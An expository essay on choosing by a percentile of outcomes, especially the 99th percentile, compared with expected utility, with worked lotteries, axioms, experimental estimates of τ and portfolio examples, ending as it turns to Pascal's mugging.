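# Choosing by a high percentile of outcomes, and the case against it

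## Risky choices and percentiles of outcomes

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between options with uncertain results. Most of its rules assign each option a single number, and the agent takes the option with the largest. In the orthodox theory, that number is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A percentile criterion instead uses the value at one point in the option's spread of outcomes, such as the median, which the option has an even chance of reaching, or the 99th percentile, which it has only about one chance in a hundred of reaching. Charles Manski proposed choosing this way in 1988. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, later worked out the conditions an agent's preferences must meet to fit the rule.

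### Prospects and quantiles

A prospect is an option with an uncertain outcome, described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with three prizes. X is the amount the lottery pays.

| Outcome x | Probability of x | P(X ≤ x) | P(X ≥ x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
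| $200 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| $300 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The third column gives the distribution function, F(x), which is the probability that the prospect pays x or less. For a level τ (tau) between 0 and 1, the τ-quantile is the lowest outcome at which F is at least τ. The 0.6-quantile of this lottery is $200, because F is 0.5 just below $200 and 0.7 at $200. A percentile is a quantile with its level given in hundredths, so $200 is also the 60th percentile.

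At τ = 0.5, F equals 0.5 from $100 until $200, so any amount between the two could be called the median. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, define the two usual choices. The left, or lower, quantile is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least τ, here $100. The right, or upper, quantile is the point above which F exceeds τ, here $200. The two are equal whenever F has no flat stretches, so the choice between them matters only for prospects with gaps between their outcomes.

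Authors differ over whether to use the lower or the upper quantile. Rostek and *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) use the lower one, and *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) describes that choice as standard practice. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats the two as separate criteria.

The upper version is more natural for the 99th percentile, so from here on the 99th-percentile value of a prospect means the largest x such that P(X ≥ x) ≥ 0.01. This is the highest level that the prospect has at least a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding. For the lottery in the table, it is $300. The choice of convention matters for a ticket that pays a prize with probability exactly 1% and otherwise nothing. Its 99th-percentile value is the prize under the upper convention but zero under the lower one, because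 F already reaches 0.99 at zero.

Some papers also count the level from the top of the distribution. In a paper on repeated betting, *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*, Long (2026) defines the upper α-quantile as the largest amount that the bettor reaches or beats with probability at least α. This is the convention above with α = 1 − τ, so the 99th percentile is Long's quantile at α = 0.01. A small level can therefore mean great optimism in one paper and great caution in another.

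### Expected utility

The average payout of the lottery is 0.5 × $100 + 0.2 × $200 + 0.3 × $300 = $180. Expected utility theory keeps the averaging but replaces the dollars with utilities, numbers that express how good each outcome is for the agent:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is its utility. If an agent values the second hundred dollars less than the first, its utility grows more slowly than the money, and it will turn down some gambles with a good average payout.

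Expected utility depends on how far apart the utilities are as well as on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two even gambles, one between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, the other between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the best outcome is assigned 10 instead of 5, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 against 3. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to calculate an expected utility, but it is enough to find a percentile, which Rostek stresses as an attraction of percentile criteria.

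The standard way to measure the distances is to ask about gambles. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, and changing them doesn't affect these proportions.

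This procedure takes for granted that she judges lotteries by their average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the missing argument in 1944. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the expected utility formula, for some utility function, exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, preferring one or being indifferent.
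- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not reverse her ranking.

Most people would say they wouldn't accept any chance of dying for $10, yet they would cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, which carries a very small chance of death. Their behavior is consistent with continuity, even though continuity seems suspect when one of the outcomes is death.

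Independence is the more contested of the last two axioms, because of a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in the 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is identical except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. This pattern violates independence, since the two choices differ only in a prize common to both options. Some philosophers conclude that these people are making a mistake, others that the axiom is too strict.

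Choosing by a percentile of outcomes violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. In any gamble between $0 and $300, the 99th-percentile outcome is either $0 or $300, whatever the odds, so no such gamble is ranked equal to a guaranteed $150. This violation does not settle whether the rule is a bad one, because the axioms themselves are disputed.

### Stochastic dominance

A weaker requirement, to respect first-order stochastic dominance, has far fewer opponents. One prospect first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding each outcome level, and a higher chance for at least one level. For example, raising the $200 prize in the table's lottery to $250 increases the chance of getting more than $220 from 0.3 to 0.5 and doesn't reduce the chance of exceeding any other amount, so the improved lottery dominates the original. To see this,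 an agent needs to know only that more money is better than less.

Often neither prospect dominates the other. Compared with the lottery, a guaranteed $150 has a better chance of beating $120 but a worse chance of beating $250. Dominance doesn't rank such pairs, so decision theory needs a further rule, such as comparing the prospects' averages or a given percentile of their outcomes.

Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, give two equivalent conditions for one prospect to dominate another. The first is that the average of every increasing function of the outcome is at least as high for the dominant prospect, and higher for some such function. The second is that its quantile is at least as high at every level, and higher at some level. The first condition implies that no expected-utility maximiser who prefers more to less will rank a dominated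 prospect above the one that dominates it, and the second implies the same for percentile maximisers.

However, a percentile maximiser may be indifferent between the original lottery and the improved one, because adding $50 to the middle prize leaves the 99th-percentile value at $300. Manski and Tetenov, who study how to turn sample data into decisions, think it is evident that a method of evaluation should respect dominance, but they see no compelling reason to evaluate by averages alone.

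### From the worst outcome to the best

Two old rules, maximin and maximax, require knowing which outcomes are possible but not their probabilities. Under maximin, you choose the option whose worst outcome is best, and under maximax, the option whose best outcome is best. Rostek observes that these rules are the two ends of the percentile family, at τ = 0 and τ = 1, with the median halfway between.

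As τ rises, the agent switches from the certain $150 to the lottery. At τ = 0 the lottery is worth $100, its worst prize, so she takes the $150, and she does the same at every level below 0.5. At 0.5 the lottery's upper quantile jumps to $200, so she takes the lottery. (An agent who uses the lower quantile would still take the $150 at exactly 0.5, so the convention on ties can decide a choice.) The lottery is worth $300 at every level from 0.7 to 1, including the 99th percentile and maximax (τ = 1). The definitions need some care at the extreme levels. At τ = 1 the upper quantile would be the largest x that the prospect reaches with probability at least zero, but every number meets this condition, so we use the best possible outcome instead.

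Rostek interprets τ as the agent's attitude to downside risk, from extreme aversion at 0 to extreme tolerance at 1. She objects that both extremes base choices on outcomes that may be very unlikely. A strict maximin agent would never invest or drive a car, while a maximax agent would give up almost anything for a ticket with a large enough jackpot, however slim the chance of winning. An agent who chooses by the 99th percentile is not quite so reckless, because she ignores jackpots with less than a 1% chance, but she treats likelier ones just as the maximax agent does.

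In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested another rule between maximin and maximax, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* sets out. Under this rule, an agent with too little evidence to assign probabilities should take a weighted average of each option's worst and best cases. If the weight on the best case is α, the lottery scores (1 − α) × $100 + α × $300, which beats a certain $150 once α is above a quarter. The score would be the same if the chances of the three prizes were 98%, 1% and 1%, but the median would drop to $100. The 99th-percentile value would still be $300, which gives some idea of how close choosing by that percentile is to maximax.

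### Percentiles, targets and averages

A high percentile is easy to confuse with a high average, or with a high probability of reaching some fixed target. Three prospects pull them apart:

- A pays $60 for certain.
- B pays $1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing.
- C pays $100,000 with probability 0.5% and otherwise nothing.

Someone who needs $50, and cares about nothing else, should take A, which is sure to provide it. Prospect B has the highest 99th-percentile value, at $1,000, compared with $60 for A and zero for C. C has the highest average payout, at $500, compared with $60 for A and $10 for B. The 99th-percentile value of C is zero because the chance of winning its prize is below 1%, and it would remain zero if the prize were a thousand times larger. Choosing by a high percentile therefore favours only those long shots that are likely enough to affect the outcome at that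 percentile.

Targets and percentiles are still closely related. A prospect's 99th-percentile value is at least t exactly when the prospect has at least a 1% chance of paying t or more. An agent with a fixed target chooses the option most likely to reach it, while a percentile maximiser fixes the probability at 1% and chooses the option that offers the highest amount at that probability. She could do this by gradually raising a target and eliminating each option once its chance of reaching the target drops below 1%. At $60 both A and B remain, but just above $60 only B does, so she chooses B, although it leaves her with nothing 99 times in 100.

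The difference matters most when the available prospects change. Someone who needs $50 has no use for a version of B with a bigger prize, as long as A is available. For the percentile maximiser, no amount is enough, so she will give up what she has for any new prospect that offers a 1% chance of something better.

An agent who picks whatever has the best 99th percentile never ranks a dominated prospect above the one that dominates it, so dominance alone cannot show that her rule is wrong. The four axioms count against it only for those who accept them. The rest of the case has to come from what the rule leads her to choose and what she ends up with, and that depends on whether she applies it to one choice or a long series, and on whether she alone bears the losses.

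## What a percentile criterion assumes, and which percentiles people use

Percentile criteria need only a ranking of outcomes. Manski's *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty* (1988) considers an agent who maximises a quantile of her utility and another who maximises her chance of exceeding a fixed target level of utility. Manski showed that each agent's choices stay the same under any renumbering of the outcomes that keeps their order, and that neither agent ranks a dominated prospect strictly above the one that dominates it.

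### Why the curvature of utility makes no difference

In expected utility theory, the curvature of an agent's utility function represents her attitude to risk. Take again the lottery with prizes of $100, $200 and $300, at probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which pays $180 on average. An expected-utility maximiser whose utility equals the number of dollars she gets prefers it to a certain $175. If her utility is the square root of that number, the lottery has an average utility of 13.02 and the certain $175 has a utility of 13.23, so she takes the $175. A 99th-percentile maximiser takes the lottery under either utility function, because its 99th-percentile prize is $300, which has more utility than $175 under both.

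The same holds for every prospect and every continuous, strictly increasing utility function u. Let q be the 99th-percentile value of a prospect X, which is the largest x for which P(X ≥ x) ≥ 0.01.

1. Since u is strictly increasing, u(X) is at least u(x) in exactly the cases where X is at least x. The two events therefore have the same probability.
2. X reaches q with probability at least 0.01, so u(X) reaches u(q) with probability at least 0.01.
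3. Now take any utility level above u(q). Either it equals u(x) for some x greater than q, and u(X) reaches it with probability below 0.01, or it is higher than any value u can take, and the probability is zero.
4. So u(q) is the highest level that u(X) reaches with probability at least 0.01, which makes it the 99th-percentile value of u(X).

Nothing in the argument depends on the figure 0.01. Writing Qτ(X) for the τ-quantile of X, at any level τ between 0 and 1,

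Qτ(u(X)) = u(Qτ(X)).

Quantiles commute with increasing transformations, which means that transforming the outcomes and then taking the quantile gives the same result as taking the quantile and then transforming it. Averages don't have this property. In the example, the average of the square roots is 13.02, but the square root of the average is 13.42.

When an agent compares X with Y, she asks whether u(Qτ(X)) is greater than u(Qτ(Y)). This is true exactly when Qτ(X) is greater than Qτ(Y), so she can ignore u and compare the percentiles of the money directly.

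Choosing by a percentile requires a single ranking of outcomes. For example, the central bank in *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* cares about both inflation and output, so it has to decide how to trade one off against the other before it can rank outcomes.

### The axioms

Commuting with increasing transformations nearly defines a quantile. Christopher Chambers proved in 2009 that the lower quantiles are the only measures of a prospect that respect stochastic dominance in its weak form, satisfy a technical one-sided continuity condition, and commute with every continuous and strictly increasing function. Fadina and colleagues later used a single axiom, ordinality, which requires the measure to commute with all continuous increasing functions, including those with flat stretches. Among measures that depend only on the prospect's distribution, the lower and upper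 quantiles are the only ones that satisfy it.

The first step of their proof shows why such a measure can't average outcomes. Suppose a prospect pays either $100 or $200, and the measure assigns it $150. Some increasing function leaves $100 and $200 unchanged but shifts every amount in between. Applying it doesn't change the prospect, so the measure should stay at $150. But the measure has to commute with the function, which moves $150, so its value would also have to change. The measure therefore can't fall in a gap in the distribution, and this forces it to be a quantile of that distribution at some level.

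The remaining step is to show that the level is the same for every prospect. Suppose the measure assigns the value p to a prospect that is equally likely to pay any amount between 0 and 1. For any bounded prospect without gaps, some increasing function turns the first prospect into it and maps p to its p-quantile. Most of the proof extends this result to prospects that have gaps or are unbounded.

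Fadina and colleagues also give a version for preferences. Suppose an agent considers each prospect exactly as good as some sure amount, judges prospects only by their distributions, and never reverses a ranking when the same continuous increasing function is applied to all the outcomes. Then she is a quantile maximiser, unless she is indifferent between all prospects or prefers less to more.

These results take the probabilities as given. Rostek does not. She works in a framework due to the statistician Leonard Savage, in which an agent chooses between acts that assign an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the theorist has to infer both her beliefs and her rule from the choices. Rostek's five axioms are, in rough terms:

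- Ordering: the agent can rank all acts consistently.
- Pivotal monotonicity: each act has a pivotal event, and the outcome on that event fixes the value of the act. The other outcomes can change without affecting her preferences, as long as the better ones don't fall below the pivotal outcome and the worse ones don't rise above it.
- Comparative probability: if she treats one event as likelier than another, changing the outcomes elsewhere doesn't make her treat it as less likely.
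- Non-degeneracy: she strictly prefers some act to some other act.
- Event continuity: certain strict preferences between two-outcome bets survive a small enough change in the events.

An agent satisfies all five conditions if and only if she maximises a quantile. Her choices uniquely determine the quantile's level, τ, and if τ is strictly between 0 and 1, they also determine a unique set of probabilities for events.

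Those probabilities are hard to infer from choices between simple bets. Suppose a median maximiser thinks one event has a 30% chance and another has a 20% chance. She is indifferent between a prize on the first and the same prize on the second, because the median outcome of both bets is nothing. Rostek's method adds a third event, with a 25% chance, to both bets. The chances of winning are now 55% and 45%, so only the first bet has the prize as its median, and her choice shows which of the two original events she considers likelier. For a 99th-percentile maximiser, a theorist would have to begin with events less likely than 1%, because the maximiser values a bet on any likelier event as highly as the prize itself.

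Pivotal monotonicity is the most demanding of the five axioms. For a 99th-percentile maximiser facing the three-prize lottery, winning $300 is the pivotal event, and she doesn't care if the other two prizes are cut to zero. The axiom also implies that the guaranteed amount she considers equal to a prospect is always one of the prospect's outcomes. Someone who thinks the size of the other outcomes should count has a reason to reject the axiom, and the theorem is no reason to reconsider.

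Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao extended the theory to choices over time in 2019, and in 2022 gave axioms for both the one-period and the many-period case. Liu, de Castro and Galvao (2026), in *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation*, summarise the model. The agent values her situation today at

V(today) = u(today) + δ × Qτ(V(tomorrow)),

where δ is the weight she puts on the future. An expected-utility maximiser would have an average in place of Qτ. The recursion keeps her plans consistent over time, at a price that only shows in repeated choices.

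The curvature of the utility function matters again in this model because the agent adds up utilities from different periods. Curvature determines how willing she is to move consumption from one year to another, while τ alone determines her attitude to risk. In the standard expected-utility model, a single curve determines both, and Liu and colleagues consider separating them an advantage.

None of these theorems gives a reason to prefer one level over another, since the 1st percentile, the median and the 99th percentile all satisfy ordinality. Fadina and colleagues single out the median, among distributions without gaps, by requiring the measure to commute with decreasing functions as well as increasing ones. A statistician may want this so that switching from gains to losses doesn't turn the 99th percentile into the 1st. It's less clear why a decision maker should want it, since better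 and worse outcomes are not interchangeable to her.

### What the agent gains by ignoring distances

Rostek thinks practitioners like quantiles for two reasons, ordinality and robustness. Ordinality helps when outcomes come in categories, such as careers, online ratings or grades from A to F. Grades don't specify how far apart an A and a B are, so a comparison of expected utilities may depend more on the numbers assigned to the grades than on the options. Ordinality also helps a government that sets policy for people with different utility functions and wants to assume only that everybody prefers more to less.

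Robustness matters most for prospects with fat tails, where extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average or leave it without a finite value. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands heads, and win $2 if it takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the average payout, which is therefore infinite. It stays infinite if the organiser cuts every prize to a tenth, so an agent who goes by average payouts values the two games equally. The 99th-percentile value of the original game is $128, because the chance of winning at least $128 is 1/64, which is above 1%, and the chance of winning at least $256 is 1/128, which is below 1%. In the reduced game it is $12.80.

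This is an advantage over average payouts, but a smaller one over expected utility, because an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function has an upper bound also ranks the original game above the reduced one. The percentile maximiser gets a finite answer only because she ignores the rare, enormous prizes that make the average infinite, so whether that is a merit depends on whether those prizes should count.

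Rostek gives another example of robustness, in which a planner asks citizens how dense a highway network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the planner is going to build the average of the answers, someone who wants a little less than the average has a reason to answer 0 to lower it. In a large population, almost everyone answers 0 or 1. If the planner uses the median instead, nobody gains by exaggerating, since lowering an answer that is already below the median doesn't change the median. In Rostek's simulations, the median produced higher expected welfare at every population size, even though the planner wanted to maximise total utility. This seems a good argument for using medians to combine people's reports, but it gives one person much less reason to evaluate her own prospects by their median.

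Rostek herself advises against quantile maximisation when the spread of outcomes matters. An agent who judges options by a single quantile has no general reason to diversify.

### How τ measures the attitude to risk

Because the curvature of the utility function doesn't affect the choice, only τ reflects an agent's attitude toward risk. *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two lotteries. Lottery A pays $6 with probability 0.3 and $10 with probability 0.7. Lottery B pays $2 with probability 0.8 and $16 with probability 0.2.

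| Level τ | Quantile of A | Quantile of B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | $6 | $2 | A |
| Between 0.3 and 0.8 | $10 | $2 | A |
| Above 0.8 | $10 | $16 | B |

B is the riskier lottery because its bad outcome is worse and its good outcome is better. The two distribution functions cross once, at a height of 0.8. For amounts below $10, B is at least as likely as A to pay that amount or less, and from $10 up to $16, A is more likely to. B's function therefore reaches any level below 0.8 at a lower outcome than A's does, so B has the lower quantile there. Above 0.8, B has the higher quantile.

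Manski observed that when two distribution functions cross once, agents with τ below the crossing prefer the safer prospect and agents with τ above it prefer the riskier one, apart from ties. So if one agent chooses the safer prospect, an agent with a lower τ never strictly prefers the riskier one. The distribution functions of a sure amount and any gamble with outcomes both above and below it always cross once.

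Risk aversion under expected utility can vary with wealth and with the size of the gamble, but τ is the same for every choice, which can look odd. A median maximiser prefers A to B, and would do so even if B offered a 20% chance of a $16 million top prize. An agent with τ = 0.99 prefers B, however bad B's likelier outcome becomes.

Percentile maximisers and expected-utility maximisers can make different choices about insurance. In an example based on the US Medicare drug benefit, Rostek assumes that losses are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and that insurers charge a fair price, so full cover costs a certain 0.5. An expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility function buys it. A percentile maximiser judges going without insurance by a single outcome, a loss of 1 − τ, so she prefers no cover to full cover whenever τ is above 0.5. At τ = 0.99, she behaves as if her loss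 would be 0.01. When insurers also offer partial plans, Rostek finds that only an agent with τ = 0 insures fully.

### Where independence and continuity fail

A 99th-percentile maximiser breaks the independence axiom, because mixing each of two prospects with the same third one can reverse her ranking of them. Suppose she can choose between a 1.5% chance of 10 (otherwise 0) and 5 for certain. Each mixture in the table gives her the original prospect if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

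| Prospect | 99th-percentile value |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 10 |
| 5 for certain | 5 |
| Coin toss between the 1.5% gamble and 0 (0.75% chance of 10) | 0 |
| Coin toss between the sure 5 and 0 (50% chance of 5) | 5 |

She prefers the gamble to the sure 5, but she prefers a half chance of 5 to a half chance of the gamble. The coin toss halves every probability of winning, which matters to her only because one of them falls below 1%. She therefore chooses the 5 if she must commit before the toss, but the gamble if she can wait until the coin lands heads.

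Critics of independence can cite the Allais choices, but these offer limited support for maximising a percentile, because caring about one fixed percentile does not explain why the choices seem reasonable. The first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a prospect with a 33% chance of $2,500. An agent maximising the 99th percentile prefers the option with a chance of $2,500 in both choices, so she obeys the axiom that many people break. No percentile criterion makes both of the common choices strict preferences. Only an agent with τ around 0.01 or lower strictly prefers the certain $2,400, and at that level both options in the second choice are worth nothing to her.

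Her violation of continuity shows up at the 1% mark. A ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.99%, and otherwise nothing, has a 99th-percentile value of 0. Raise the probability to 1% and the value jumps to 10. (Rostek's event continuity is a weaker, one-sided condition, which is why a quantile maximiser can satisfy it.)

Because of this jump, the agent would pay any amount less than the prize to raise her chance of winning from 0.99% to 1%, but nothing to raise it from 1% to 99%. If the prize is 10, for example, paying 9 for the first change still leaves her with a 99th-percentile value of 1 instead of 0. She gives far too much weight to the first change and none to the second, which seems a better objection to the rule than the fact that she violates an axiom.

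### The levels people use

Some industries use percentiles. Banks report Value-at-Risk, usually the 1st or 5th percentile of the return on an investment. De Castro and colleagues describe the use of Value-at-Risk as maximising a low quantile, but Rostek points out that practitioners typically use it to limit their options while they maximise the average. Oil and gas executives look at the production levels that a well has a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of exceeding. The level with a 10% chance is the 90th percentile, though they consider it alongside the other two.

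De Castro and colleagues ran an experiment with 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona in February and March 2020 to find out how common quantile maximisation is among individuals. In the first part, each student made 242 choices between a safer lottery paying $6 or $10 and a riskier one paying $2 or a top prize. The top prize was $16 in half of the choices and $24 in the other half. Within each half, each lottery's probability of paying the lower amount ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and students faced every combination of the two probabilities. At the end, each student received a $5 fee plus the payoff from one decision, which a computer picked from the whole session.

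The researchers then fitted two models to each student's choices, each with one free parameter. The parameter was τ in the quantile model and the exponent γ of the utility function u(x) = x^γ in the expected-utility model. They classified each student by whichever model predicted more of her choices correctly. Depending on the cut-off they used for a prediction, 19 to 25 of the 61 students fitted the quantile model better, 35 to 40 fitted expected utility better, and one or two were ties. On average, the two models' success rates differed by less than one percentage point.

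The average estimate of τ was 0.42. About 80% of the students had estimates between 0.3 and 0.6, and relatively few were higher. When the researchers treated the whole group as a single decision maker, the estimate was 0.35. A subject with τ = 0.99 would have stood out, because she would have taken the riskier lottery whenever it had any chance of paying its top prize, which was in ten elevenths of the choices. But the probabilities moved in steps of 0.1, so the design couldn't have distinguished her from someone with τ = 0.91.

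Changing the top prize from $16 to $24 tested the quantile model more sharply, because a quantile maximiser should make the same choices in both halves. The average estimates of τ barely changed, at 0.38 in both halves for women and 0.44 and 0.46 for men. But the students chose the riskier lottery more often when it paid $24, which a fixed τ cannot explain. They responded less than the expected-utility model would predict with a constant γ, so their behaviour may fall between the two models, or the group may have included some people who fit each.

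In the second part, the students chose a rule for a computer to follow for them in each of eight rounds with different payoffs. Three of the rules maximised the average of earnings, of their square root, or of their square. The other three were percentile rules, which maximised the amount that the student had at least a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of earning. The most popular averaging rule was average earnings, and the most popular percentile rule was the median. Nineteen students chose a percentile rule in at least five of the eight rounds, and 29 chose an averaging rule that often.

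The figure of 19 is weaker evidence than it looks, because half the rules on the menu were percentile rules and about 22 of the 61 students would have met the same standard by picking at random. The stricter count is more informative: ten students chose percentile rules in at least seven rounds, compared with about two expected from random picking. Another twelve chose averages in at least seven rounds, and the remaining 39 switched between the two. The highest percentile on the menu was the 75th, so nobody could choose the 99th.

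An estimate from outside the laboratory is similar. Liu and colleagues used the many-period model to estimate τ from the consumption and assets of 525 US households between 2005 and 2009. Data on a single kind of asset can't identify τ, because different levels can fit equally well with different values of the other parameters. The researchers therefore used two measures of wealth, financial assets and total assets, and looked for the level at which the model's conditions for optimal saving held for both. They estimated τ at 0.402 (95% confidence interval 0.342 to 0.463).

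There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on this number. The model gives all households the same τ. It measures the return on assets by their growth, which also includes any new savings. And the estimated weight on the future, δ, is 1.197, with a confidence interval entirely above 1. Taken literally, this means that households care more about the next period than the present one, though Liu and colleagues describe the estimate as around 1.

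In *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule*, Gabriel Montes-Rojas and colleagues infer a separate τ for the US Federal Reserve in each quarter from late 1954 to mid-2025. They assume that the Fed wants inflation close to 2% a year, output close to its potential and small changes in interest rates. For each τ from 0.01 to 0.99, they calculate the interest rate that a quantile maximiser with these aims would set, then assign the Fed the τ whose rate is closest to the actual one. By this estimate the Fed was mostly dovish, which they interpret as less concern about bad outcomes, with some hawkish periods. But the method returns a τ for every quarter even when none fits well, and it attributes the effects of anything else that moved interest rates to τ. An estimate near 0.99 might mean only that the actual rate was outside the range the model could produce.

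A good fit would be little evidence that anyone ought to choose this way. Some students may have picked the median rule because they found it easy to understand. De Castro and colleagues also acknowledge that a more flexible utility function, or a theory in which people overweight or underweight probabilities, might have fit the data better than both of their models. Even if everyone maximised the median, people might do better by another rule. Few people choose at levels near 0.99, which doesn't prove that it would be wrong to do so, but a defender of the 99th percentile can't appeal to common practice. An agent at the levels measured so far, around 0.4, takes lottery A in the table above and is more cautious than someone who maximises the median.

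## A single choice at the 99th percentile

Suppose an agent has to choose once between three prospects. A pays $100 for certain. B has a 2% chance of paying $101 and otherwise loses $1,000,000. C has a 0.9% chance of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays $99.

| Prospect | 1st percentile | Median | 99th percentile | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| B | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | $101 | −$979,998 |
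| C | $99 | $99 | $99 | $9,000,098 |
| Best by this measure | A | A | B | C |

A median maximiser takes A. B will most likely cost her a million and C will most likely pay $99, so both have medians below $100. An agent who maximises the average takes C, because a 0.9% chance of a billion adds $9 million to the average and she risks only a dollar to get it. A 99th-percentile maximiser takes B, which she values at $101. The chance of a billion in C is just under 1%, so she values C at $99 and ranks it last.

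Her choice depends on the exact level of τ. Below 0.98 she would choose A, and from 0.991 upwards she would choose C, so she would choose B only in a range about one percentage point wide. None of the axioms for percentile criteria favours 0.99 over 0.995. Yet an agent who uses 0.99 will almost certainly lose a million, while one who uses 0.995 can't end up with less than $99.

### What the 99th percentile leaves out

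An expected-utility maximiser could also prefer B to A, but only if going from $100 to $101 mattered to her more than 49 times as much as going from losing a million to gaining $100. A 99th-percentile maximiser will take B even if she thinks that losing the million would ruin her life and that the extra dollar is trivial, because she considers neither when choosing.

She also ignores outcomes above the chosen percentile. Suppose someone improves B so that its 2% chance of $101 becomes a 0.9% chance of $1 billion and a 1.1% chance of $101. The 99th-percentile value is still $101, so she would pay nothing for the improvement.

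If the chance of winning in C rises from 0.9% to 1%, its value to her goes from $99 to $1 billion. Every percentile has a threshold like this, and the blog post *Median Expectation & Robust Utility* (2013) notes that the median's is 50%. The problem also matters in practice, because people have to estimate most probabilities and hardly anyone can tell a 0.9% chance from a 1.1% chance. An error of that size changes the average of C from about $9 million to about $11 million, but it changes the 99th-percentile value by nearly $1 billion.

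Finally, compare B with B*, a prospect with the same two outcomes but a 98% chance of the $101. B* dominates B, and most people would pay a great deal to exchange B for B*. Both have a 99th-percentile value of $101, so the percentile maximiser, who respects dominance only weakly, is indifferent between them.

She could adopt a tie-breaking rule and take the dominating prospect whenever two values are equal. That helps only if the improvement is free. If B* costs a cent, it pays at most $100.99, and she strictly prefers B. Her choice no longer violates dominance, since only B can pay the full $101. But she has refused to spend a cent to cut her chance of losing a million dollars from 98% to 2%.

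### Paying for risk

In B the extra risk comes with one extra dollar. Normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, show what a percentile maximiser will give up for risk in general. A normal distribution has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures its spread. We can write its outcome as X = μ + σZ, where Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Z exceeds 2.33 with a probability of about 1%, and X exceeds μ + 2.33σ in exactly the same cases. So the 99th-percentile value is

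Q₀.₉₉(X) = μ + 2.33σ.

The agent will therefore give up to 2.33 units of mean for one more unit of standard deviation. Offered either $100 for certain or a normally distributed prospect with a mean of $80 and a standard deviation of $10, she values the second at $103.30 and takes it, although it has only a 2.3% chance of paying more than $100. She gives up $20 of expected value to take on risk, whereas a risk-averse person gives up expected value to avoid it, as when buying insurance.

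A median maximiser values the same prospect at μ. She ignores the spread, so she ranks normal prospects just as someone who goes by averages would. A 1st-percentile maximiser values the prospect at μ − 2.33σ, subtracting as much for spread as the 99th-percentile maximiser adds. She would give up the certain $100 for a prospect with a standard deviation of $10 only if its mean were more than $123.30.

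These attitudes lead to extreme portfolios. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (Baruník, Sárkány and Janásek, 2026) considers an investor who divides her wealth between a risky asset and a safe one for a single period. Any given percentile of her final wealth changes at a constant rate as she shifts money into the risky asset, so she maximises that percentile by investing everything or nothing in it. Suppose the safe asset returns 3%, and the risky asset's returns are normally distributed with a mean of −10% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The risky asset's 99th-percentile return is about 37%, so an investor maximising the 99th percentile puts all her money in it, while one maximising the median puts in nothing.

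The most common justification for using percentiles in finance doesn't extend to high ones. Baruník and colleagues connect low percentiles to safety first, a principle proposed by the economist A. D. Roy in 1952, under which an investor tries to keep her wealth above some minimum. If the 1st percentile of her wealth is at that minimum, she has about a 1% chance of falling below it, but if the 99th percentile is there instead, the chance is about 99%.

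Choosing by a high percentile can still be profitable when risky assets have higher average returns than safe ones. Baruník and colleagues tested strategies for τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on eleven portfolios of US stocks, using data not used to fit the strategies. The strategy for τ = 0.9 earned the highest average return but gave weaker protection against losses, while the one for τ = 0.1 earned the most relative to its risk. But these assets offer investors higher average returns for bearing risk, whereas the agent in the example above buys a risky asset that loses money on average.

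### Long shots and Pascal's mugging

Many people who propose percentile rules want to escape a problem with averages. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment based on Pascal's wager about God, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return, such as saving trillions of lives. He is almost certainly lying. But if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a higher average value than keeping it.

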